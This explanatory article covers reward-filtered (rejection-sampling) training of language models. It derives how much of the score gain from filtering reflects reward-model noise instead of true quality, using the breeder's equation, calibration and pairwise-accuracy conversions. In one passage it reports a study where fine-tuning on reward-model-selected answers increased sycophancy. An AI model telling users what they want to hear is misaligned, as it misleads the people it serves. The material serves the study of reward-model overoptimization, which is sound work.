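# How much of the gain from reward-filtered training data is selection on reward model noise

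## What is reward-filtered training, and how can it select for noise?

In reward-filtered training, developers improve a language model by having it write many answers, scoring them automatically, and training the model further on the highest-scoring ones. The method is also called rejection sampling or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It works because high-scoring answers are, on average, better than the ones the model would otherwise give. But every automatic scorer makes mistakes, so an answer can score highly because it is good, because the scorer overrated it, or both. A rise in score therefore tends to overstate the rise in quality.

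### Language models and reward models

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. To generate text, software picks the next piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The user's text is called the prompt, and the text generated after it is the answer. Because each piece is picked at random, the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary.

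After its first training on large amounts of text, such a model is a poor assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, prompted the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Developers turn such a model into an assistant in several further stages, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model prompts paired with good answers and adjust it to make those answers more probable. In other stages, they use feedback on answers the model itself has written.

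People can give that feedback directly, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that picking the best answer from a group takes them far less effort than writing a good one. Picking by hand is still slow, so developers train a reward model to do it. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. The score stands in for true quality, meaning whatever the developers want to select for, such as correctness or users' considered preferences.

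The training data for a reward model are pairwise comparisons. For their Llama 2 chat models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, had annotators write a prompt, read two answers from two variants of the model, and choose the better one. They gathered about 1.4 million such choices. The reward model itself usually starts as an ordinary language model, to which developers add a small final layer that yields one number. They then fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

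P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. As Lambert notes, only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. A score of 3 on its own therefore doesn't indicate how good an answer is.

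Reward models make errors because annotators disagree with one another, the comparisons cover a small part of what a language model might write, and the fitted reward model is an approximation. On comparisons Meta held back for testing, its helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choice 63.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### One round of filtering

Lambert describes rejection sampling as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in this part of post-training. A round begins with a set of prompts, often the ones from the earlier supervised fine-tuning. The current model writes n answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The developers keep the top answers and fine-tune the model on them. They may then repeat the procedure with the improved model.

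That last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the kept answers. It doesn't use their scores, so an answer kept because of a scoring error counts as much as one kept because it was good.

Developers can choose the top answers in two ways. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, while pooling keeps the highest-scoring fraction of the answers to all prompts. In Lambert's example, which has five prompts and four answers to each, the mean score of all twenty answers is 0.51. Best-of-n keeps five answers with a mean score of 0.76. The top five from the pool have a slightly higher mean, 0.78, but two of them answer the third prompt and none answer the fifth. Pooling may also favor some prompts merely because the reward model gives all their answers high scores. This can happen if annotators compared only answers to the same prompt, because training with the Bradley-Terry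 formula then doesn't determine how scores for one prompt should compare with scores for another.

A company can also use best-of-n without any training, by drawing n answers to a user's question, scoring them and showing the user only the winner. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques. Best-of-n used this way leaves the underlying model unchanged, so the company has to pay for n answers every time. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws the extra answers only once, for training, after which the model should give better answers on a single draw. An overrated answer shown to a user affects only that user, but one used as a training example can affect the model's later answers, depending on whether the model can learn whatever misled the scorer. If the reward model overrates long answers (a systematic error), the model learns to write longer ones.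 If the overrating is tied to nothing the model could reproduce (a one-off error), the model learns no such habit, though the overrated answer may have displaced a better one.

### Six answers to one prompt

An invented example shows how selection favors answers that were scored too high, even when the scorer has no overall bias. Suppose a model writes six answers to one prompt. Each answer has a true quality from 0 to 10, and its score equals that quality plus an error.

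| Answer | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| B | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| C | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| D | 7 | +2 | 9 |
| E | 3 | +1 | 4 |
| F | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Across the six answers, the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with quality. Best-of-6 keeps D. The score gain is the mean score of the kept answers minus the mean score of all the answers, here 9 − 5 = 4. The realized gain is the same difference measured in true quality, here 7 − 5 = 2. The other two points of the score gain come from the scorer's error on D. Answer B was better than D but was not kept because the scorer underrated it.

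The filter still helped here, since D's quality of 7 beats the average of 5. But a high score comes from high quality, a favorable error, or both, so sorting by score sorts partly by error. An answer picked at random has an expected error of zero, while the highest-scoring answer has a positive one. A second scorer with independent errors would be expected to give D about 7. Luck makes up exactly half of the gain only because of the numbers chosen for this example, and its share would be larger with a worse scorer and zero with a perfect one.

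The idea is much older than language models. In 1886 Francis Galton reported that the children of unusually tall parents are also tall, but on average closer to ordinary height than their parents, a pattern now called regression to the mean. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain value, the highest bid tends to come from a company that has overestimated it, which economists call the winner's curse. Plant and animal breeders developed a theory of the same effect because they choose parents by what they can measure and need to predict how the offspring will turn out. They call the score gain the selection differential and the realized gain the response to selection.

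### Llama 2 and the "potential gain"

Llama 2 is the best documented early case of the method at scale. Meta's team trained five successive versions of the chat model with human feedback, using only rejection sampling for most of them. In each round, they drew several answers per prompt from the latest version of their largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and scored them with their best reward model at the time. They then fine-tuned on the top answer, which Touvron and colleagues called the "new gold standard". The smaller models trained on the largest model's answers. Through the third version, each round used only samples from the previous version, and the third version was worse than its predecessors at composing rhyming lines. The team then added the best samples from all earlier rounds, which they reported fixed the problem.

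Touvron and colleagues plotted the highest and the median score among N answers, for N from 1 to 100, averaged over their training prompts. The highest score rises with N, while the median stays flat. They interpret the gap between the two curves as the "potential gain" a model could make by training on its top-scoring answers.

That is correct for the gain in score, but calling it a gain in quality assumes that an answer's lead in score equals its lead in quality. The curves cannot test this assumption, because the reward model that picked the winners also scored them. Random scores would also produce a flat median and a rising maximum, even though the kept answers would be no better than the rest. In the six-answer example, the highest score is 9 and the median is 4, so the potential gain is 5, but the winner's true quality is only 2.5 above the median quality.

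Meta's team cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. As a precaution, they collected new human comparisons on each version's answers to keep the reward model up to date. They also checked their results against a second reward model trained on open data and saw no divergence. Three annotators rated a set of answers on a seven-point scale, and answers with higher reward model scores tended to get higher ratings. This is good evidence that the scores carried real information, but it does not establish how many rating points a given gap in score corresponds to, which the potential gain depends on.

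Meta's comparison of Llama 2 with ChatGPT gives better evidence. The later versions of Llama 2 beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety when Meta's own reward models were the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, the advantage shrank, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. So only part of the improvement showed up under a judge that had played no part in the selection. The rest is hard to interpret, because GPT-4 makes errors of its own and the two judges may favor different qualities.

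### Where developers use filtered data now

*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists data filtering as one of the standard uses of a reward model, alongside reinforcement learning and best-of-n at answer time. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) describes filtering with a learned reward model for a system that suggests queries to chatbot users. For each conversation, the model writes 50 candidate suggestions, the reward model ranks them, and the top three distinct ones go into the fine-tuning data. This selection is strict and depends entirely on one reward model's scores.

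*GLM-5* (2026) first trained its model to generate slides by reinforcement learning against a set of reward functions for layout and appearance, then used the same functions to filter fine-tuning data. If the model had learned to exploit a flaw in those functions during the first stage, slides that exploited it would pass the filter in the second.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) applies score filtering to pretraining data. NVIDIA used Google's Gemma-4-31B-it to translate English documents into Indian languages and then grade each translation from 0 to 100 against the source. It kept translations that scored at least 75 and sent the rest back for rewriting and a second check. The twelve main languages account for about 2.5 trillion tokens of the resulting text, although the Super model trained on only a small part of the collection. NVIDIA warns that a model grading its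 own translations may favor them.

When a task's outcome can be checked, developers now often filter with a pass-or-fail test. For *Marathoner* (2026), Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 programming tasks in three software environments. The team kept a run only if it passed every unit test, then fine-tuned a much smaller model on the remaining 40,820 runs. Because the smaller model learns from a stronger model's answers, part of any improvement comes from the stronger model and would appear without a filter. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) filters between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage writes four solutions per question, and only those with a verified answer can become training data. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek did something similar for its R1 reasoning model of January 2025, using a round of rejection sampling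 and then fine-tuning on about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others.

Some pipelines use both kinds of scorer. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a coding agent proposes several candidate actions at each step, and a generative reward model (a language model that judges against written criteria) picks one to execute. The finished run enters the training data only if it passes the final check. The training data can therefore include actions that the reward model picked by mistake, as long as the run passes that check.

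Filtering is not universal. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports one phase of fine-tuning that used every generated run, correct or not. DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with a generative one in the post-training of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That change concerns reinforcement learning, but it suggests some dissatisfaction with reward models that output a single number.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives direct evidence that a trained model can pick up traits that the scorer rates highly. In its experiments, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top reward model in the ranking by Malik and colleagues, picked among a model's answers. Fine-tuning on those picks reduced some kinds of bad behavior but systematically increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

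### The question

Suppose a filter raises the mean score of the training answers by S. How much does it raise their true quality? After developers fine-tune a model on those answers, how much of that quality gain remains in the model's unfiltered answers to new prompts?

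## How does a gain in score divide into quality and noise?

If a scorer's errors are independent of quality and both are normally distributed, the realized gain in quality equals the gain in score times the scorer's reliability, ρ². Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality. Plant and animal breeders have used the same rule, called the breeder's equation, for more than eighty years.

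### The breeder's equation

A breeder who wants taller plants can measure height but not the genes behind it. Height also depends on soil, weather and luck, which a plant does not pass on. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *Response to Selection for continuous traits*, writes the measured trait as the sum of a breeding value (the inherited part) and environmental noise.

The selected parents exceed the population mean by S. Some of that lead comes from their genes and some from good growing conditions. Their offspring inherit the genes but grow up in conditions of their own, which on average are ordinary, so they exceed the old mean by a smaller amount, R. The breeder's equation, which Houchmandzadeh credits to the American geneticist Jay Lush, is:

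R = h²S, where h² = σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_E²)

Here σ_A² is the variance of breeding values and σ_E² is the variance of the environmental noise. The heritability, h², is the inherited share of the total variance. If plants average 100 cm, the breeder keeps a group averaging 120 cm, and h² is 0.4, the offspring should average 108 cm.

Breeders use the equation to plan their programs. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* gives the gain from one breeding cycle as h² × i × σ_p, where i is the selection intensity and σ_p is the standard deviation of the measured trait. A breeding program can raise h² by improving or repeating its field trials, and raise i by testing more plants or keeping fewer.

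They also use the equation to estimate h² from measured values of R and S. *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching* did this over ten generations of Arabidopsis, a small weed common in laboratories. In each generation, R was the difference between the selected plants and a control population. The control removes changes unrelated to selection, such as the effect of a good season.

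In breeding, R (the response to selection) is measured in the offspring and depends on how they are bred. *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding* notes that R is half as large if a breeder selects only the mother plants and leaves the pollen to chance. For filtered answers, R is measured on the kept answers themselves, before any training.

### The same rule for scored answers

Suppose each answer to a prompt has a true quality q and receives the score

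r = q + e

where the error e averages zero and is independent of q. Both q and e follow normal distributions, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. Because they are independent, their variances add up: σ_r² = σ_q² + σ_e². The covariance of score and quality is just σ_q², since the error contributes nothing to it. The score-quality correlation is therefore

ρ = σ_q² / (σ_q σ_r) = σ_q / σ_r

and its square, σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²), has the same form as heritability.

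Now take all the answers that have some particular score r. With normal distributions, their average quality lies on a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the score:

E[q | r] = μ + ρ²(r − μ)

Here μ is the mean quality, which is also the mean score. An answer that scores one point above the mean is, on average, ρ² points above the mean in quality.

The filter uses nothing but the score, so among answers with equal scores it cannot favor the better ones. The line therefore holds for the kept answers as it does for all answers. Averaged over the kept answers, r − μ becomes the score gain S, and E[q | r] − μ becomes the realized gain R:

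R = ρ²S

The noise share, 1 − R/S, is then 1 − ρ².

A second form of the rule is often more useful. The score gain equals the selection intensity times the standard deviation of the score, S = iσ_r, and σ_r equals σ_q/ρ. Substituting both gives

R = iρσ_q

Breeders use this version when they select on an index that combines several traits. *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* gives the response as the product of the selection intensity i, the standard deviation of true merit, and the correlation between merit and index. For best-of-n, i is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*).

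Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the same straight line for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They described selection pressure as dividing between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. If quality has three times the variance of the noise, three quarters of a score gain is quality. They also proved that the line holds approximately when the noise is not normally distributed, provided quality is normal and the noise is small and bounded. AI safety researchers call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which Meta's team cited for Llama 2.

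Hu and Tang tested the rule on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, a model proposed four rewrites. Hu and Tang picked the one that scored best on a small set of test questions, then compared its lead over the average rewrite on those questions with its lead on separate ones. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead remained on the separate questions, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and sets of 8 to 256 questions, the normal formula predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064. It overestimated the fraction where a few rewrites were disastrously bad, and using the actual distribution of quality cut the average error to 0.034. This test favors the rule because the scoring errors came from the chance selection of a small set of questions, which is close to independent noise, while a reward model's errors also have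 other causes.

Their model also separates out errors that all candidates share. If a reward model overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, and so do S and R. For best-of-n, ρ must therefore be the correlation among answers to the same prompt. A correlation computed across many prompts also reflects differences between prompts, which best-of-n cannot use.

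### An example with sixteen answers

In this example, ρ = 0.7, n = 16 and σ_q = 1, so one unit is one standard deviation of true quality. The value of ρ is only illustrative. Reliability is 0.7² = 0.49, and i is 1.766. The scores have a standard deviation of 1/0.7 = 1.43, larger than that of quality because they include the errors.

- The score rises by S = 1.766 × 1.43 = 2.52.
- True quality rises by R = 0.49 × 2.52 = 1.24.
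- A perfect scorer, with ρ = 1, would have raised quality by 1.77.

Noise makes up 51% of the 2.52 gain in score, and the remaining 1.24 is a gain in quality. Perfect selection would have raised quality by 1.77, so the scorer's errors reduced the attainable gain by only 30%.

Both figures are correct. The 51% is 1 − ρ² and measures how much of a rise in score a developer should discount. Taking the rise at face value would overstate the improvement by a factor of two. The 30% is 1 − ρ and measures how much a developer could gain by paying for a better scorer and using it on the same sixteen answers.

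The percentages differ because they are fractions of different totals. The score gain is 2.52 points, but a perfect scorer choosing among sixteen answers would gain only 1.77. About 1.3 points of the score gain are noise. Of these, 0.76 are above 1.77, so no filter could have turned them into quality. Better scoring would have replaced the other 0.53 with quality.

The table repeats the calculation for other scorers, with the same sixteen answers.

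| ρ | Score gain | Realized gain | Noise share (1 − ρ²) | Loss against a perfect scorer (1 − ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.89 | 0.53 | 91% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 3.53 | 0.88 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 2.52 | 1.24 | 51% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 1.96 | 1.59 | 19% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0% | 0% |

The worst scorer shows the largest score gain because its errors spread the scores out, which makes the highest scores higher. A developer therefore can't use the size of the score gain to judge which of two reward models is better. The noise share is 1 + ρ times the loss, so for a good scorer it is nearly double the loss.

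More sampling can make up for a weak scorer, but with ρ = 0.7, it would take the best of a little over 100 answers to match a perfect scorer's best-of-16.

### Why the noise share depends on units

The noise share compares a gain in score with a gain in quality, so both must be in the same unit, but they rarely are. A Bradley-Terry score is on a scale of log-odds that annotators will prefer one answer to another, while quality may be measured as a percentage of correct answers or a rating out of seven. For scores on any scale, the straight line that predicts quality from score has slope b = ρσ_q/σ_r, and the rule becomes R = bS. The slope equals ρ² only when the score is quality plus independent error.

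Doubling every score doubles S but doesn't change R, because the filter still keeps the same answers. In the example, the apparent noise share would rise from 51% to about three quarters. A scorer that ranked every answer perfectly but doubled the differences between them would have an apparent noise share of 50% and no noise. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the result unchanged. The loss against a perfect scorer compares two gains in quality, so the scale of the scores doesn't affect it.

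A developer can also shrink the scores toward their mean. In the example, multiplying each score's distance from the mean by 0.49 reduces the score gain from 2.52 to 1.24, exactly the realized gain. The new score r is a calibrated prediction of quality, E[q | r] = r, so answers that score 2, for example, have an average quality of 2. Selection with such a score produces no disappointment on average, and the noise share is zero.

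Calibration corrects the forecast but doesn't change which answers the filter keeps. Their quality is still 1.24 above the mean, compared with 1.77 for a perfect scorer, so the loss of 1 − ρ remains.

A score can be unbiased without being calibrated. Suppose r = q + e, with score and quality both measured from the mean. Answers whose true quality is 2 then have an average score of 2, so the score is unbiased. But answers that score 2 have an average quality below 2, so the score is not calibrated. The *AISC team report*, from the research program AI Safety Camp, proves that, as a result, a score that is unbiased for every fixed option still overstates the option it is used to select. The "potential gain" in the Llama 2 report would therefore have to be multiplied by b to forecast the gain in quality.

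### The calibration objection

One objection is that a reward model's score is a prediction fitted to human choices, not an answer's true quality with noise added. Training with the Bradley-Terry formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so when there is little evidence about which of two answers annotators would choose, the best prediction gives them nearly equal scores. The scores should then already include a discount for uncertainty, much like the shrunken scores above. If so, the gain in score roughly predicts the gain in quality, and the 51% figure comes from using the wrong model of the error.

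Other fields try to make estimates hold up after selection. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that decision makers who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of its estimate. The paper recommends adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods before choosing. Animal breeders select on estimated breeding values and check them by comparing early predictions with later ones based on more data, using a regression described in *Use of the linear regression method to evaluate population accuracy of predictions*. A slope of 1 means that the predictions hold up, and a slope below 1 means that the selected animals will tend to fall short of them. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 test questions, the winners' measured lead overstated their real lead by 5.0 percentage points on average. Shrinking the measured lead by multiplying it by an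 estimated reliability brought the average to within 0.6 points of the real lead.

The objection is correct if E[q | r] = r at every score among the answers being filtered. In that case, any filter based on r alone will select answers whose average quality matches their average score, however strict the filter is. But a reward model is calibrated, at best, on data like its training data, and the filter applies it to different data.

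Part of the difference arises because a strict filter keeps answers from the extreme top of the score range, where there are few training comparisons. The essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* accepts that calibration largely removes predictable disappointment, since people stop trusting an estimate that repeatedly comes out too high. But this relies on experience with similar cases, so extreme values that have rarely come up remain a concern. The risk grows with n, the number of answers sampled per prompt. If a reward model is wrong only in its top 1% of scores, best-of-4 picks an answer from that region about 4% of the time, and best-of-64 does so about 47% of the time.

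*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a predictive model is accurate and calibrated on data from randomly assigned treatments, and its errors occur where data are sparse. Choosing the treatment with the best predicted outcome leads to that sparse region, where the real benefit is zero. Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem because it can only choose among answers the language model writes.

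Optimization also moves answers away from the ones the reward model learned from, which weakens the link between score and quality, as Gao and colleagues point out. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model rewards length without limit, even after extra length stops helping. Even without such a shift, scores may be calibrated over all prompts together but overconfident among the answers to a single prompt, which are the only ones that best-of-n compares.

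Gao and colleagues also provide evidence. They rescaled their reward models to fit the preferences of a stronger gold scorer on held-out comparisons, yet under strong selection the reward model scores still exceeded the gold scores. A single correction fitted to ordinary answers was evidently not enough. The objection therefore rules out treating 1 − ρ² as the noise share of a learned reward model without further checks. The true share depends on the slope b among the candidates being filtered, so b has to be measured there.

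### The Price equation

The split between quality and noise doesn't itself require normal distributions. The Price equation, named after George Price, who worked on the mathematics of evolution around 1970, gives it exactly for any filter and any set of answers. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes the total change in the mean of a trait z as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

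In biology, w is an individual's fitness, w̄ is the average fitness, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its descendants. For a filter, w is 1 for each answer it keeps and 0 for each answer it drops, and z is true quality. The first term is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of everything after selection, which here means any difference between the kept answers and what a trained model writes.

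A short derivation shows why the first term equals the realized gain. The mean quality of the kept answers is the average of wq over all answers, divided by w̄. Subtracting the overall mean quality leaves

R = Cov(w, q)/w̄

We can check this against the six answers in the earlier table. The filter kept only D, with quality 7 and score 9, so w̄ is 1/6. The average of wq is 7/6, and w̄ times the mean quality is 5/6. The covariance is therefore 2/6, and dividing by 1/6 gives R = 2, as before. The same steps with scores give S = 4. The straight-line rule is less accurate here. The variance is 22/6 for quality and 30/6 for scores, so reliability is 0.73 and the rule predicts a realized gain of 2.9 instead of 2. The rule describes the average over many such draws, and in this draw the error on D happened to be large.

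Because r = q + e, the score gain splits in the same way:

S = Cov(w, q)/w̄ + Cov(w, e)/w̄

The last term is the noise in the score gain.

For best-of-n, the weights have a simple form. Let u be an answer's rank among all possible answers to the prompt, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The chance that the winner has a rank near u is proportional to nu^(n−1). If Q(u) is the average quality at that rank, then

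R = ∫ Q(u) nu^(n−1) du − μ

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Gui and colleagues build their analysis on this identity. With n = 16, half of all winners come from the top 4.2% of the ranks. The reward model's accuracy in the lower half of its range therefore hardly matters.

Frank has called the Price equation a tautology, as its critics have, but he argues that restating a quantity in an equivalent form can still be useful. The equation's practical limitation for filtering is that calculating R from it requires measuring the true quality of the answers. Predicting R from scores alone requires an assumption about how quality depends on score.

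### What the simple formula assumes

The main assumption is that average quality is a linear function of score. Any filter that uses only the score then satisfies Cov(w, q) = b Cov(w, r), so R = bS however strict the filter is. If the relationship is not linear, the ratio of R to S changes as the filter becomes stricter, so a ratio measured at best-of-4 may not hold at best-of-64.

Houchmandzadeh derives the exact condition for R to stay proportional to S under every possible filter. The distributions of quality and noise must have matching shapes, meaning that the Fourier transform of one is a power of the other's, up to a constant. Two normal distributions satisfy this. The ratio of R to S can also equal heritability when the distributions aren't normal, although Houchmandzadeh concludes that it can't. If quality and noise follow the same distribution, of any shape with finite variance,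 then by symmetry quality accounts on average for half of any score's distance from the mean, and heritability is also one half. The article's counterexamples use distributions with tails so heavy that their variance is infinite, which leaves heritability undefined.

The article's simulation is closer to practice. It gave a million individuals breeding values clustered around two points, then added normal noise. The sum of breeding value and noise looked roughly bell-shaped, but R/S changed with the cutoff. The quality of answers to a mathematics problem could easily cluster in the same way, since some are correct and some are wrong.

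The formula also assumes that the errors have the same variance for every answer. A reward model may score long technical answers more erratically than short factual ones. The erratically scored answers are then overrepresented among the highest scores, and ρ overstates the scorer's reliability in that range, where selection takes place. Gui and colleagues prove that if the errors are largest for poor answers, a large enough n can push quality below that of a random pick.

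Finally, the formula assumes that errors are independent of quality. If they are not, the slope becomes

b = (σ_q² + Cov(q, e)) / σ_r²

A calibrated score, for example, underrates the best answers and overrates the worst, so its errors have a negative covariance with quality, just large enough to make b equal to 1. A scorer that exaggerates differences has a positive covariance. The formula doesn't imply either sign for scorers in general, and the covariance may change along the score range. For instance, if annotators cannot tell a very good answer from an excellent one, a reward model trained on their choices may rank ordinary answers well but order the top few almost at random.

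## How reliable are reward models on the answers they must rank?

Applying the rule R = ρ²S requires a value for ρ, which developers of reward models seldom publish. They usually publish pairwise accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Under ideal conditions, an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.71. But most published accuracies come from pairs of answers that are easier to tell apart than samples from a single model. Studies that compare answers to the same prompt mostly find correlations between about 0.2 and 0.7.

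### Correlation within a prompt

Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, so a correlation pooled over many prompts can overstate how well a scorer selects. If some prompts are easy, all their answers will be good, and a scorer can rate them all highly without being able to tell which is best.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared a judge's accuracy across all answers with its accuracy among answers to the same prompt. It used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. GPT-5, the judge, scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data when all answers were pooled, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81%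 of the variance in the reference scores. Agreement within prompts therefore contributed only about 0.06 of the pooled 0.47, so a judge that ordered the answers to each prompt at random could still have reached 0.41.

Landesberg repeated the comparison with five judges on 500 of the prompts. The last column of the table gives the realized gain from best-of-4 as a share of the gain a perfect scorer would have produced.

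| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of the achievable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Under the normal model, this share should equal ρ. The within-prompt correlation is within six percentage points of the share for all five judges, while the pooled correlation is always too high. Squaring the within-prompt correlations gives reliabilities from 0.05 to 0.49. Landesberg also rescaled the judges' scores without changing their order, which raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average but left the realized gain almost unchanged.

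Most of these comparisons were between answers from different models or from one model given different instructions. In a pilot that drew all the answers from one model, the pooled correlation was 0.70, but the judge picked the best of four answers only 27% of the time and captured 2% of the achievable gain. These figures are very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts.

Correlations are likely to be lower among one model's answers, because these usually differ less in quality than answers from several models. Since ρ² = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²), a smaller spread in quality lowers ρ even if the scorer's errors stay the same. Suppose σ_e = 0.5. Reliability (ρ²) is 0.8 among answers from a mix of strong and weak models with σ_q = 1, 0.5 among samples from one model with σ_q = 0.5, and 0.2 among samples from one model with σ_q = 0.25. The same reward model would rank about 85%, 75% and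 65% of random pairs correctly in the three cases.

A scorer's measured reliability falls when the answers it scores are close in quality, an effect psychologists call range restriction. Zhu (2026) simulated this in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, using a judge that checks answers against a list of ten points and gets 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. Changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved a standard reliability coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. A developer therefore can't carry a reliability figure from one set of answers over to a different set.

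### From pairwise accuracy to correlation

Two random answers to the same prompt differ by Δq in quality and Δr in score. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when Δq and Δr have the same sign. If quality and score are jointly normal, so are the differences. Their correlation is still ρ, because taking differences doubles both variances and the covariance.

After scaling both differences to a standard deviation of 1, we can write

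Δq = X and Δr = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Y

where X and Y are independent standard normal variables. Plotted as a point on a plane, (X, Y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. One line through the origin separates positive from negative Δq, and another separates positive from negative Δr. The angle between the lines is arccos(ρ). The signs differ only in the two opposite wedges between them, which take up a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of all directions. The accuracy is 1 minus this fraction, or

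accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Solving for the correlation gives ρ = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)).

| Pairwise accuracy | ρ | Reliability (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 85% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

In the middle of this range, raising accuracy from 65% to 75% more than doubles the reliability. Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 matched 63.2% of annotators' choices, which would give it a ρ of 0.40 and a reliability of 0.16.

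Easy pairs inflate the ρ calculated from accuracy. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to the four serious ones for each prompt, the GPT-5 judge's accuracy on pairs it didn't tie rose from 67.6% to 88.2%. The formula converts 88.2% to a ρ of 0.93, although the judge had become no better at telling the serious answers apart.

Noisy labels make a reward model's measured accuracy too low. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) cites 25% as the usual rate of disagreement in preference data. If two annotators disagree on 25% of pairs and make independent errors, each is wrong on about 15%. A perfect reward model would then match only 85% of one annotator's choices. With the same error rate, Meta's 63.2% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 69% and a ρ of 0.55. This correction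 assumes that annotators are equally likely to err on every pair, but they probably err most on close ones.

Ties can distort a ρ computed from accuracy in either direction. The GPT-5 judge used only about 20 different scores and gave equal ones to two thirds of the pairs. Its accuracy of 67.6% on the remaining pairs converts to a ρ of 0.53. Counting each tie as a coin toss lowers the accuracy to 55.2% and ρ to 0.16, while the measured correlation is 0.27. When Landesberg had the judge compare two answers directly, it tied only 4% of pairs and picked the better answer in 78.5% of the pairs that separate scores had tied. In a stricter best-of-4 test with a limited budget, however, direct comparison did worse than separate scores.

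Ties also complicate published agreement figures. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human votes. A judge that matched about 85% of the votes had a kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but with an 85% match that would give a kappa of 0.78. Most of the remaining gap between 0.78 and 0.48 probably comes from ties, since the 85% leaves out pairs that the human voters called a tie.

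### What the benchmarks measure

Early open reward models agreed only weakly with stronger reward models. Jinnai and colleagues trained three small reward models on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 comparisons from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for studying human feedback. Their rank correlations with a larger model trained on all 9,600 comparisons were 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36. Three public reward models had correlations of 0.32 to 0.40 with Eurus, then one of the most accurate open reward models. If these correlations are taken as values of ρ, the reliabilities are between 0.04 and 0.16. The stronger models also made errors, so the correlations with true quality may differ.

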